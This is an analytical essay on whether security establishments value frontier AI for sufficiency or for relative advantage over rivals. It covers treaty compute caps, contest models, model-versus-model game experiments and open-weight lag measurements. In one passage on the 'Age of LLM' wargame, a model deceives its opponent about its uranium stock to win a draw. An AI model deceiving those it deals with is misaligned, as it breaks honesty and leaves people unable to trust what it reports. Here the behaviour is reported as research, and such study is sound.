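# Relative military advantage and absolute sufficiency in valuing frontier AI

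## The two standards and the choice they bear on

A state's security establishment, meaning its defence ministry, armed forces and intelligence agencies, can value an AI model by whether it is good enough for the work at hand or by how far it exceeds what rivals have. These two standards lead to different answers when someone proposes that states stop training more capable models, since a state might need nothing better than it already has and still refuse to give up the chance of being ahead.

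Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts calls and messages in a dozen languages and employs too few people who understand them. It installs a language model that anyone can download on computers with no internet connection, and uses it to translate the intercepts into rough English. The translations are good enough for analysts to pick out the messages that matter, which the linguists then work on. A rival government now proposes that both states stop training better models and keep the ones they have. The head of the translation section has no objection, but the head of the section that breaks into foreign networks does, because the defences she faces keep improving and she wants a better model before her opponents have it.

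The imaginary agency's circumstances are ordinary. The CIA was already using language-processing software for translation before the current generation of models, according to Fortune (2024). Linguists are also scarce. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) gives a 2016 figure of fewer than 500 people with professional proficiency across Britain's three armed services. Spy agencies also want to run models on isolated machines so that secrets cannot leak. A separate Fortune article (2024) reported that Microsoft had to build a special installation in 2024 to run a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 this way for American intelligence. An agency that has downloaded a model can run it on isolated machines without asking anyone.

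### Training, weights and release

Training is the computation that makes a model. A program feeds very large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and gradually changes them to improve the network's outputs. The weights hold what the model has learned, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that anyone who has them can reuse, modify or adapt the model. Developers usually start with pre-training, which produces a general model from a huge body of data. Post-training then adapts that model, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of one task. Running the finished model uses the weights without changing them.

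A frontier model is one, released or not, at or near the highest capability any developer has reached by a given date. The leading American companies mostly keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) covers a recent example from a French company.

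Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, lists advantages of open-weight models that would appeal to an agency, including private hosting with no data going back to the provider, adaptation to specific tasks, and a stable base that the provider cannot alter or withdraw. Soldiers have a further reason to want a model on their own hardware, because they may lose their link to a distant data centre under electronic attack. A Pentagon contractor raised this worry in Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025).

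Release is also permanent. People can copy the file, share it and remove its safeguards, and the developer has no central point from which to monitor them, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes such a model as "impossible to retract". A treaty could ban the publication of new weights, but it could not recall those already released. Every state therefore has access to at least the open-weight baseline, which is the capability it can obtain by downloading the best open-weight model, before accounting for differences in computing power, data and skill. This baseline is some months behind the frontier (four to seven on AISI's cyber tests).

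### Good enough, or better than theirs

Let *q* be the capability of one's own model, *r* the capability of the model a rival can use, and *t* the level a task requires. Under the standard of absolute sufficiency, a model's value depends on whether *q* reaches *t*, regardless of *r*. Under the standard of relative advantage, its value depends on its edge over the rival's model, *q* − *r*. If the rival's model improves while one's own stays the same, one's own model is as sufficient as before, but its relative value falls. If both improve by the same amount, neither side gains relative advantage.

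The standards apply to tasks more than to agencies. In a threshold task, once a model is good enough, further improvement adds little or no value. Sorting intercepts by subject is probably a threshold task. In a contest task, the outcome depends on how one side's capability compares with its opponent's, as when one side attacks a network the other defends.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, does both kinds of work. Just Security points out that language models would let it synthesize thousands of intercepted documents and interpret colloquial or allusive language. A good public model might do much of that. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times report that the agency uses Mythos, a closed frontier model from the American company Anthropic, for offensive cyber operations,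 which include breaking into networks. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers are reportedly on hand to adapt the model.

Codebreaking is an even purer case. In December 2026, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relayed an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics of codebreaking. American intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and use it. A state has an enormous advantage if it alone can break others' ciphers, but its own secrets are exposed if a rival can do the same.

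Some tasks that look like threshold tasks also involve a contest with a rival. A competent reader is enough to summarise foreign news, unless someone is forging the sources. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, are probably worried that foreign intelligence services will use generative AI to plant convincing fakes in the public material their analysts read. If they do, the reader's model has to be good enough to detect fakes made by the forger's model, so *t* starts to depend on *r*.

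### What a halt gives up and what it leaves

Forgoing frontier training means giving up future models that would have exceeded the public level. Existing models can still be kept, fine-tuned and run on a large scale. How generous this is in practice depends on the terms, which one proposal states precisely enough to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

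| Activity | Status in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Any training between 10²² operations and those limits | Subject to approval and monitoring |
| Any training below 10²² operations | Free |
| Research towards more capable general models | Forbidden |
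| Running existing models | Allowed; sets of chips above the power of 16 Nvidia H100s only at declared, monitored sites |

The cap on new models is below the training compute of models that were already public when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a state could go on using R1 but could not lawfully train its equal by the same methods. Scher and colleagues accept this oddity because they see no feasible way to stop people using weights that are already out. They do think it is feasible to prevent large modifications, and they limit further training to a fortieth of the operations used for R1.

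For the translation section, the threshold that matters is the lowest, 10²² operations. Above it, a government would have to give the treaty body's staff supervised access to its training code and data, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the spot. It is hard to imagine an agency showing its intercepts to an adversary's inspectors, whatever the safeguards against copying, so secret fine-tuning would in practice stay below 10²². That still allows a good deal of fine-tuning. It is about a week on 16 H100s, and by a common rule of thumb (six operations per weight per token, a token being a word or part of one) it would let a model of 30 billion weights learn from some 55 billion tokens of text.

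The retained models would still improve somewhat. Recent gains have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). An agency with more chips could let an old model work longer on each problem. It could also keep finding better ways to prompt the model, since Scher and colleagues exclude prompting from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models.

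All of this holds whether a state stops alone or with others, but its strategic position is very different in the two cases. A state that halts unilaterally stops training more capable models while its rivals continue. In a mutual halt, rival states agree to stop or cap that training. Scher and colleagues reject a halt by the United States alone because they estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They propose a mutual halt instead, though they count the loss of the American lead as one of its disadvantages.

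### The argument under test

The argument against a halt on grounds of military advantage runs as follows:

1. Public models meet the operational needs of security establishments.
2. Every rival has the same public models.
3. Security establishments value an edge over their rivals.
4. Therefore forgoing frontier training is unacceptable to them.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual. Tests of models and evidence about what armies run can support or refute them. Premise 3 is about motives.

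Premise 1 is a concession and does not support the conclusion. If public models meet states' needs, then need is no reason to keep training, and any remaining resistance to a halt must come from the wish to be ahead. If the premise is false, a halt would be harder to accept, because states would be giving up things they need as well as an advantage.

For translation, published test scores appear to support the premise. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) compared open and closed models on a broad set of translation tests. On its main score, out of 100, the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.1-Pro averaged 94.1 and 92.1, against 92.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and 91.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's model was also one of the two judges, which may have biased the results. A second score, with an OpenAI model as judge, put the two closed models ahead, but all four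 were within 0.6 points of one another. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", which suggests that ordinary test material may no longer separate strong systems at all.

Intercepts are harder to translate than test sets. When translating between Mandarin and a group of languages that includes Tibetan and Uyghur, the same four models all scored far below their averages on the second measure, and the two open-weight models trailed the two closed ones by roughly two to four points. Tencent's small translation model, which it has released, matched Claude on these languages, so specialisation may make up the difference. People who work with military linguists are less impressed by AI translation. The officer who heads the Israeli intelligence corps' language school says in Ynetnews'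 *'Machines can't replace people'* that the Gaza war showed it was wrong to think technology could replace people in this work. The Foreign Policy Research Institute article likewise finds that linguists are better than AI at handling a language's culture and biases. The officer has a stake in his view because he runs a school for linguists. Both sources object to replacing linguists, which the imaginary agency has not done, and their objections support frontier training only if a better model would supply what the present ones lack.

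Premise 1 hardly makes sense on its own for contest tasks, because how much capability is enough depends on what rivals have. No fixed level of skill is enough to get into a defended network, for example, since the skill needed depends on the defender. So the premise can be true only of threshold tasks.

Premise 2 is secure in a narrow sense, since anyone can download the files, and rivals do use them. In June 2024, according to Recorded Future, researchers from Chinese military institutes and two civilian universities described building a military intelligence model on Meta's Llama 13B. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found from procurement documents that the People's Liberation Army was adopting DeepSeek. It is unclear how well these tools work, and Recorded Future warns that the firms selling them have reason to exaggerate. Having the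 same weights also does not guarantee the same use of them.

Premise 3 is easy to believe in a weak form, that an edge is worth something, and the NSA's use of Mythos suggests this. Other evidence is more ambiguous. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency wanted access to every available model, but this was in the context of a voluntary testing programme, and an agency that only wanted to know what dangers were coming would ask for the same thing.

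The weak form of premise 3 does not yield the conclusion. If a security establishment values an edge, it follows only that losing one is a drawback. To conclude that a halt is "unacceptable", one must add that it would in fact deprive the state of its edge, or its chance of one, and that this loss outweighs whatever the halt secures. The loss is easy to see in a unilateral halt but much less obvious in a mutual one, because an edge is a difference between the two sides, and a cap that binds both need not change it. One could strengthen premise 3 to support the conclusion on its own by holding that security establishments put the edge above everything else, but that is a far bolder claim about motives and needs its own evidence.

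There is already some evidence against it. According to the report that Constantin relayed, the Trump administration asked the AI companies to pause their work on breaking encryption after they told the NSA that they could plausibly do it. The request covered one line of research in one country, and it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Still, the government asked for restraint in a field where an advantage is about as valuable as it could ever be, while its own officials feared that a rival would steal the results.

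## How a capability lead becomes military value

How much a state would lose by giving up a lead depends on what the lead does for it, which varies by task. Estimating that loss therefore requires knowing how results on each task change with model quality.

### Value functions

For a threshold task, such as translating documents or filling in logistics forms, the simplest value function is a step. If *V* is what the finished work is worth, a model of capability *q* yields *V* when *q* reaches the required level *t*, and nothing when it does not. Few real tasks are so abrupt, since a slightly worse translator still gets most sentences right. A curve that climbs around *t* and then flattens out is more realistic:

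value = *V* / (1 + e^(−*s*(*q* − *t*)))

Here *s* sets how steeply value rises with capability. Suppose *t* is 60 and *s* is 0.2, on an arbitrary capability scale. A model at 60 then yields half of *V*, and a model at 90 yields 99.8%. Going from 90 to 100 adds about 0.2% of *V*. The formula does not include the rival's model.

In a contest task it has to appear. Finding an opponent's weakness before the opponent mends it is a contest, and so are deception, the detection of deception, and writing a battle plan that must work against somebody else's. Economists describe such situations with a contest success function, which turns what the two sides bring to the contest (call these strengths *x* and *y*) into each side's probability of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of them. The ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock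 had used to study competition for political favours, gives the side with strength *x* this chance:

*p* = *x*ᵐ / (*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ)

Hirshleifer's alternative is the difference form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *y*)))

The parameters *m* and *k* measure how steeply the outcome responds to an advantage. If *m* is 1, a side twice as strong as its opponent wins two times in three, and if *m* is 3, it wins eight times in nine. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe a low value as a noisy conflict, in which the outcome depends mostly on luck. If *m* is zero, each side has an even chance, whatever its strength. In the limit as *m* grows, the stronger side always wins, as in the engineer Frederick Lanchester's 1916 equations for battle. The parameter *k* works in the same way but applies to the gap between the sides rather than the ratio. If *k* is 0.04, a side with a lead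 of 10 points wins 60% of the time, and one with a lead of 60 points wins 92%.

The two forms give different results when both sides improve by the same proportion. If two models at 100 and 90 both double, to 200 and 180, the ratio form leaves the odds unchanged, while the difference form (still with *k* at 0.04) raises the leader's chance from 60% to 69% because the gap has grown to 20. A side with no capability is certain to lose under the ratio form but keeps some chance under the difference form. Hirshleifer therefore thought the ratio form suited open clashes with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Intelligence work is more like the second kind, although the choice of form makes little difference to the example below.

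The difference form is the smooth threshold curve with the opponent's strength *y* in place of the fixed requirement *t*, so one can think of a threshold task as a contest against an opponent who never improves.

### The public model as a floor

Assume for the moment that the model is all that counts, so that *x* and *y* are just the capabilities of the models the two sides use. A state that has trained its own model can also download the best public one, and it will use whichever is better. Its usable capability is the larger of the two numbers. It is not their sum, since a national model at 40 and a download at 90 do not make a model at 130. (A state can get a little more than the maximum by having one model check another's work, but the weaker model usually has little to add.)

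Now let the leader have a private model at 100 and the rival a model at 40, and let someone publish a model at 90. The leader stays at 100, and the rival moves from 40 to 90 overnight. The ratio form gives the leader these chances of winning:

| Steepness *m* | Rival on its own model (40) | Rival on the public model (90) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 20 | above 0.99 | 0.89 |

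At an *m* of 1, publication removes nearly all of the leader's advantage, and the leader wins barely more than half the time. At an *m* of 20, the leader still wins almost nine times in ten with the same ten-point lead over the same public model. A small remaining lead may therefore be worth very little or a great deal, and a defence ministry cannot tell which from the size of the lead alone.

The floor also means that training has value in contests only for what it adds above the public level. The rival could spend heavily to raise its own model from 40 to 85 and gain nothing in any contest, because it would still use the download. Similarly, a leader at 80 would have no lead over a rival using the download.

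A shared public model also gives each state less reason to pull ahead. Hirshleifer showed that under the ratio form two sides can never settle at zero effort, because the smallest effort by either would raise its chance of winning from a half to certainty. States that share a public model start above zero, where a small lead adds less. The slope of the ratio form at parity is *m*/4*y*, so with both sides at 90, the first extra point of capability raises a state's chance by about 0.3 percentage points if *m* is 1 and by about 5.6 if *m* is 20. A state that finds training expensive might well forgo the smaller gain, but would be much harder to persuade to forgo the larger one.

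### What anyone knows about steepness

*m* and *k* are unknown for most military uses of AI and poorly known even for ordinary battles. Jia and Skaperdas found only a small literature that estimates them, and the data are hard to work with. In the main historical collection of battles, for example, the entries for the Second World War record only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so they can't be used to fit the difference form. According to Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, researchers in other fields have found the competing formulas almost impossible to tell apart in practice, and one of the few direct comparisons used basketball results.

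Without estimates, modellers choose a value of *m* that seems to suit the kind of fighting. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) presents a version with *m* equal to 1 as natural for electronic warfare, where an anti-jamming measure works better the more its user has invested relative to the opponent, but may still fail. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) cites a suggestion that conventional war has a steep curve, which favours the richer side, and guerrilla war a flat one. These guesses are reasonable, but they do not show how steep the curve is when one language model tries to deceive another.

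The value of *m* also has no meaning apart from the scale used to measure capability. Suppose someone squares every score, so that 100 becomes 10,000 and 90 becomes 8,100. The models have not changed, but *m* must be half as large to give the same odds. Knowing that a public model has 90% of the frontier's capability therefore does not help predict who would win until someone has compared that scale with the results of actual contests. Elo ratings, which chess players use, do not solve this problem. They use a difference form in which convention fixes *k* (a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one), so they summarise who has beaten whom and cannot show what a lead on some other test is worth.

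### Stronger models against weaker ones

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models played games against each other. None used real forces or real staff plans, so they are better evidence about how advantage varies with the size of a capability lead than about how large that advantage would be in war.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate 50 card games with betting and hidden cards, which no model could have memorised, and ran 40,412 matches among twelve models. The models played each deal twice, swapping seats the second time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished 0.72 chips a game above the twelve-model average, and its older GPT-5.4 finished 0.64 above. Among the open-weight models, Gemma 4 finished 0.05 above the average, DeepSeek V3.1 0.14 below and Llama 3.3 2.56 below. Some of these open-weight models were much older than the leaders,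 so these gaps overstate the lead over the best open-weight model of the same date.

The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips over all fifty games and 5.6 over the eight hardest. Part of that increase reflects higher stakes, but after adjusting for them, Shadarevian and colleagues still found the gap 1.35 times as large. The models differed most where a good move depended on how later stages of the deal would go. If military planning is similar, a lead in planning would be worth more in a complicated campaign than in a simple one.

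In the easiest games, results stopped improving beyond a certain level of capability. Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate perfect play for 27 of the games, and there the five frontier models broke even against it, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips a deal. Even a better model could only break even against a perfect opponent in these games. Some contests therefore have a ceiling beyond which more capability brings no further advantage, as some strategists have argued about nuclear arsenals.

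A model can also lead in one contest and trail in another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of early 2026 at chess (40 games for each pair), two-player poker (20,000 hands for each pair) and Werewolf, an eight-player game in which two secret "werewolves" must deceive the rest. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and was one of the two best at Werewolf. At poker it lost money, slightly more than the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 did, though the margin of error makes the order of those two uncertain. The best poker player, GPT-5.2, won only between 57% and 76% of its matches, depending on the opponent. A single scale with states at 100, 90 and 40 is therefore a simplification, because a state might be ahead in planning and behind in bluffing with the same model.

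*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested models in something closer to a battle. In each match, two models fought on a small grid with tanks, fighters and a nuclear weapon. Each saw only what its own units could see, and the two could exchange messages and threats. Fifteen models played 54 matches. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro won nine, lost five and drew one, a slightly better record than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because some models played three matches and others fifteen, against different opponents. Ricci calculates that seven wins out of seven are compatible with a true win rate as low as 59%.

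One of the matches shows how deception helps in such a setting. DeepSeek's model told its opponent it had 25 units of uranium, the amount needed for a bomb, when it had 24. The opponent, which had 11 and could not see the other's stock, accepted a draw. Detecting the lie would have had some value to the opponent, although the claim was off by only one unit and the opponent was losing anyway.

In other experiments, the stronger model gained little, or the winner depended on the circumstances. *RuleSmith* (2026) adjusted the rules of a strategy game until two copies of a small open model were about evenly matched, then replaced one copy with a much larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini won 59% of games as one faction and 49% as the other. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between three closed models. Claude Sonnet 4 beat the newer GPT-5.2 in all three of their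 games without a deadline and lost all three that had one. Three games per condition are too few to establish anything about either model, but the complete reversal suggests that a general lead in capability did not give a dependable advantage in crises.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) kept more constant by having every model play France against the same opponents in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Larger models did better on average, and models' scores had a correlation of 0.65 with their ratings on a general leaderboard, which would account for a little over 40% of the variation in results. Kimi-K2, one of the two best performers, was an open-weight model.

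The experiments suggest that stronger models have some advantage, but they give no single value of *m*. The advantage grows steeply with a capability lead in complicated games that require a lot of planning ahead, and barely grows in games that models can already play almost perfectly or whose rules keep the two sides level.

### When forces and ground outweigh the model

Numbers of weapons, geography and training may outweigh any difference between models, and some experimental evidence supports this. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) reports results for a wargame player built on a language model in sixteen scenarios. In one scenario, the player won every match against the program commanding the blue side and none against the program commanding the red side, though it used the same model throughout. The side it played may not explain the whole difference, because the two opposing programs may not have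 been equally good.

Jia and colleagues point out that what each side brings to a war is the product of many inputs. To put the objection into the formula, let *x* be the size of a state's forces raised to the power 0.9, multiplied by the capability of its model raised to the power 0.1, and let *m* be 5. The contest as a whole is fairly steep, but its steepness with respect to the model is only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If forces are equal, a side with a model at 100 has a 51% chance of beating a side with a model at 90. If the side with the better model has half as many forces as its opponent, its lead raises its chance of winning from 4.2% to 4.5%.

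The function can account for the advantage of ground in a similar way. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version that multiplies one side's term by a constant, for instance because that side is defending. If the defender's term counts double, a leader at 100 attacking a rival at 90 wins 36% of the time when *m* is 1 and 80% when *m* is 20. The ten-point lead outweighs the defender's advantage only if *m* is above about 6.6.

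Historical evidence also seems to support the objection. Jia and Skaperdas summarise a study by Rotte and Schmidt of battles since 1600, in which an advantage in leadership was associated with a 45-point rise in the attacker's chance of success, and advantages in morale, intelligence and logistics with rises of between 20 and 27 points. The estimate for technology was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Historians scored these qualities knowing who had won, so they may have overrated the victors' leadership. Technology could also have failed to predict who won because opposing armies often had similar weapons, a condition that open-weight models help to create. Much of AI's military value may also come through factors the study found important, such as intelligence and logistics.

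So the objection is strong when a model is a small part of a large effort, such as a battle between two armies over a river crossing, but weak when the model does most of the task itself. Searching software for flaws, for example, doesn't require troops or favourable terrain, and public models are still some months behind in AISI's cyber tests, as noted above.

Knowledge of the enemy can also make up for a weaker model, so an agency with a good spy may be no worse off than one with a better model but no spy. Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against fixed strategies and gave some of them a full description of the strategy they faced. The description improved results by 0.72 chips a game, which is about the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemma 4. The estimate is rough, and the true figure could be as low as 0.19 or as high as 1.30.

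### Thresholds that move

A more serious objection is that an opponent may be able to raise *t* for the threshold tasks. For example, a forger can raise it for analysts who read foreign news. An agency that decides a public model is good enough has assumed that *t* will not change.

One can let the requirement depend on the rival's capability *r*:

*t* = *t*₀ + *c* × *r*

If *c* is zero, the task is a pure threshold task. If *c* is 1 and *t*₀ is zero, the smooth threshold curve becomes exactly the difference form, and the task is a contest. Most tasks that involve an opponent, even indirectly, probably lie between the two. In a forgery-detection task where *t*₀ is 20 and *c* is 0.8, an agency facing a forger with a model at 40 needs a model at 52, so the public model at 90 is more than enough. If the forger then downloads the public model too, the requirement rises to 92, and the agency can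 no longer meet it with that model.

Not every threshold moves like this. If they all did, absolute sufficiency would be an empty idea and the value of all military AI would depend on relative advantage. Even in the forgery case, raising *t* takes more than a good model. The forger must get the fakes in front of the right analysts, and the agency can lower *t* again by checking a document against another source or refusing material it cannot trace. Many other tasks give an adversary no such means of raising the threshold. A foreign government cannot make a request for spare parts harder to fill in just by training a better model. It would have to get into the supply system and tamper with the records, and the contest would then be over access to the system. An assessment of a threshold task should therefore identify who, if anyone, would benefit from making it harder and has the means to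 do so.

### A mixed portfolio

Most agencies have several kinds of tasks. Suppose a hypothetical agency's AI work would be worth 100 units a year if everything went perfectly, and its rival uses the public model at 90. For simplicity, the threshold tasks follow the step function with fixed thresholds, and the contests follow the ratio form.

| Task | Value at stake | Value function | Using the public model (90) | Using the leading model (100) | Gain |
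|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 40 | Threshold at 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Logistics forms | 30 | Threshold at 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Detecting deception | 20 | Contest, *m* = 1 | 10 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Finding network weaknesses | 10 | Contest, *m* = 20 | 5 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Total | 100 | | 85 | 89.4 | 4.4 |

The better model adds about 5% to the value of the agency's work, and nearly all of that comes from the task with the least at stake. If using it costs an extra 1 unit per task, the agency should buy it for the network section and give everyone else the cheapest model that meets their thresholds. The better model would also help the deception analysts, but the benefit would be smaller than the extra cost.

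The decision depends on guesses about *m*. If the two contests exchanged their values of *m*, the gain from detecting deception would be 7.8 units and the gain from finding weaknesses would be 0.3, so the agency should make the opposite purchase. The agency could estimate *m* by running both models against the same opposition in exercises and counting the results. It would learn more this way than from any comparison of benchmark scores.

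An agency may also want the leading model only to avoid falling behind. If the rival moves to 100 while the agency stays at 90, the value of the network task falls from 5 units to 1.1, a loss as large as the gain from being ahead. Because value changes so steeply with relative capability, an agency has reason both to seek a lead and to fear falling behind, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which motive is behind a purchase.

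Absolute sufficiency can also favor the leading model over the cheap public one. Suppose that the translation section works on rare languages and its threshold is 95 instead of 60. The public model now yields nothing on that task and the leading model yields all 40 units, roughly nine times what it adds in the two contests together. The agency would have a much stronger reason to want the better model, even if it had no rival.

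## How far the open-weight baseline levels states

The scores in the examples above, 90 for the best public model and 100 for the leader, are illustrative. Researchers measure the real distance either as a capability gap (the difference between two models' scores on the same scale at the same date) or as a lag (the time between a frontier model reaching a level and a trailing model matching it).

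### What the measurements show

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the latest date when the best model of any kind was still not significantly better. The time since that date, which Epoch AI counted as the lag, averaged four months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

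The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the US government. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, following the same S-shaped curve as the smooth threshold function in the last section. A 400-point lead in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. In April 2026 CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, about the level of GPT-5, which had come out some eight months before. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

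In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a separate index of cyber skills, against 171 for the two best closed models, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Its predecessor GLM-5.2, released in June, was the strongest open-weight model in AISI's cyber tests and the subject of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The newest figures, from 3 December, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on that index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

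| Measurement | Period | Tasks | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months | 7 points |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months | 8 points |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | General | About 8 months | 460 points (CAISI's scale) |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | General | About 6 months | |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months | |
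| AISI on GLM-5.2 | Summer 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 in 2025) | |
| Mantell and Stewart on GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | 11 points |
| Raschka on Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | General | 3 months | 31 points (Artificial Analysis's scale) |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. One of them, abstract reasoning, consisted of a single test, on which DeepSeek's model scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. That test counted as much as three mathematics competitions on which the two models were nearly level. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, so the fall in the lag from eight months to six may partly reflect the change in tests. AISI also found a shorter lag on narrow cyber tasks (four months) than on long simulated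 attacks (nearly seven). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in visual reasoning, measured with photographs of half-assembled furniture.

The measured lag also depends on whether developers have seen the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leaders. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had any results and included some that are not public. On one of the private benchmarks, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can train for a test they can see. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that Chinese developers will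 keep up wherever someone can build a training exercise that resembles the benchmark, although Lambert thinks it naive to attribute their success to this alone. An intelligence agency's intercepts and target networks are not in any public benchmark, so eight months is probably a better guess for the lag on its work than three or four.

The estimated lag also depends on statistical choices. Epoch AI redraws its benchmark scores at random many times, recalculates its index each time, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. If Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag for early 2026 would be six months instead of four. Trends are even less reliable. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend of Artificial Analysis's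 main index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't believe this result, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of three months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) objects to using any fixed set of benchmarks over several years, since each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

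Almost all of these figures compare open-weight models with publicly available closed models. Epoch AI points out that leading developers sometimes hold back their best models, so the true lag may be longer. This matters more to governments than to ordinary users. If an agency receives a model two months before its release, its lead over a rival that depends on downloads is two months longer than the published lag.

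### Points and months

The gap in score and the lag in time can move in opposite directions. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January, and the top score rises to 104 in July and 120 in September. An open-weight model that scores 100 in July is 4 points and six months behind. If its successor scores 104 in October, it is 16 points but only three months behind. The lag has halved while the gap has quadrupled, because the frontier advanced much more in September than in July.

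Something similar seems to have happened with cyber skills in 2026. AISI found a shorter lag than in 2025, but the closed models that GLM-5.2 had matched dated from November 2025 and February 2026, before April, when GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever observed. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57% on a benchmark of how powerful an attack a model can build from a known browser flaw. By October, the jump also showed in the lag measured in months, as GLM-5.3 still scored below both April models on Epoch's cyber index. However, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself.

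A single release can change the gap overnight. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on the Epoch index from 169 to 174 when it came out on 9 November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so the gap grew by 5 points that day, while the lag grew by one day. A given model's lag grows by one day each day whatever the frontier does, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

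An average rate of progress does not convert a gap in points into a gap in days. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points and 93 days behind, or a third of a point per day. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 45 points behind, which would be 135 days at the same rate, but Raschka's figure was 177.

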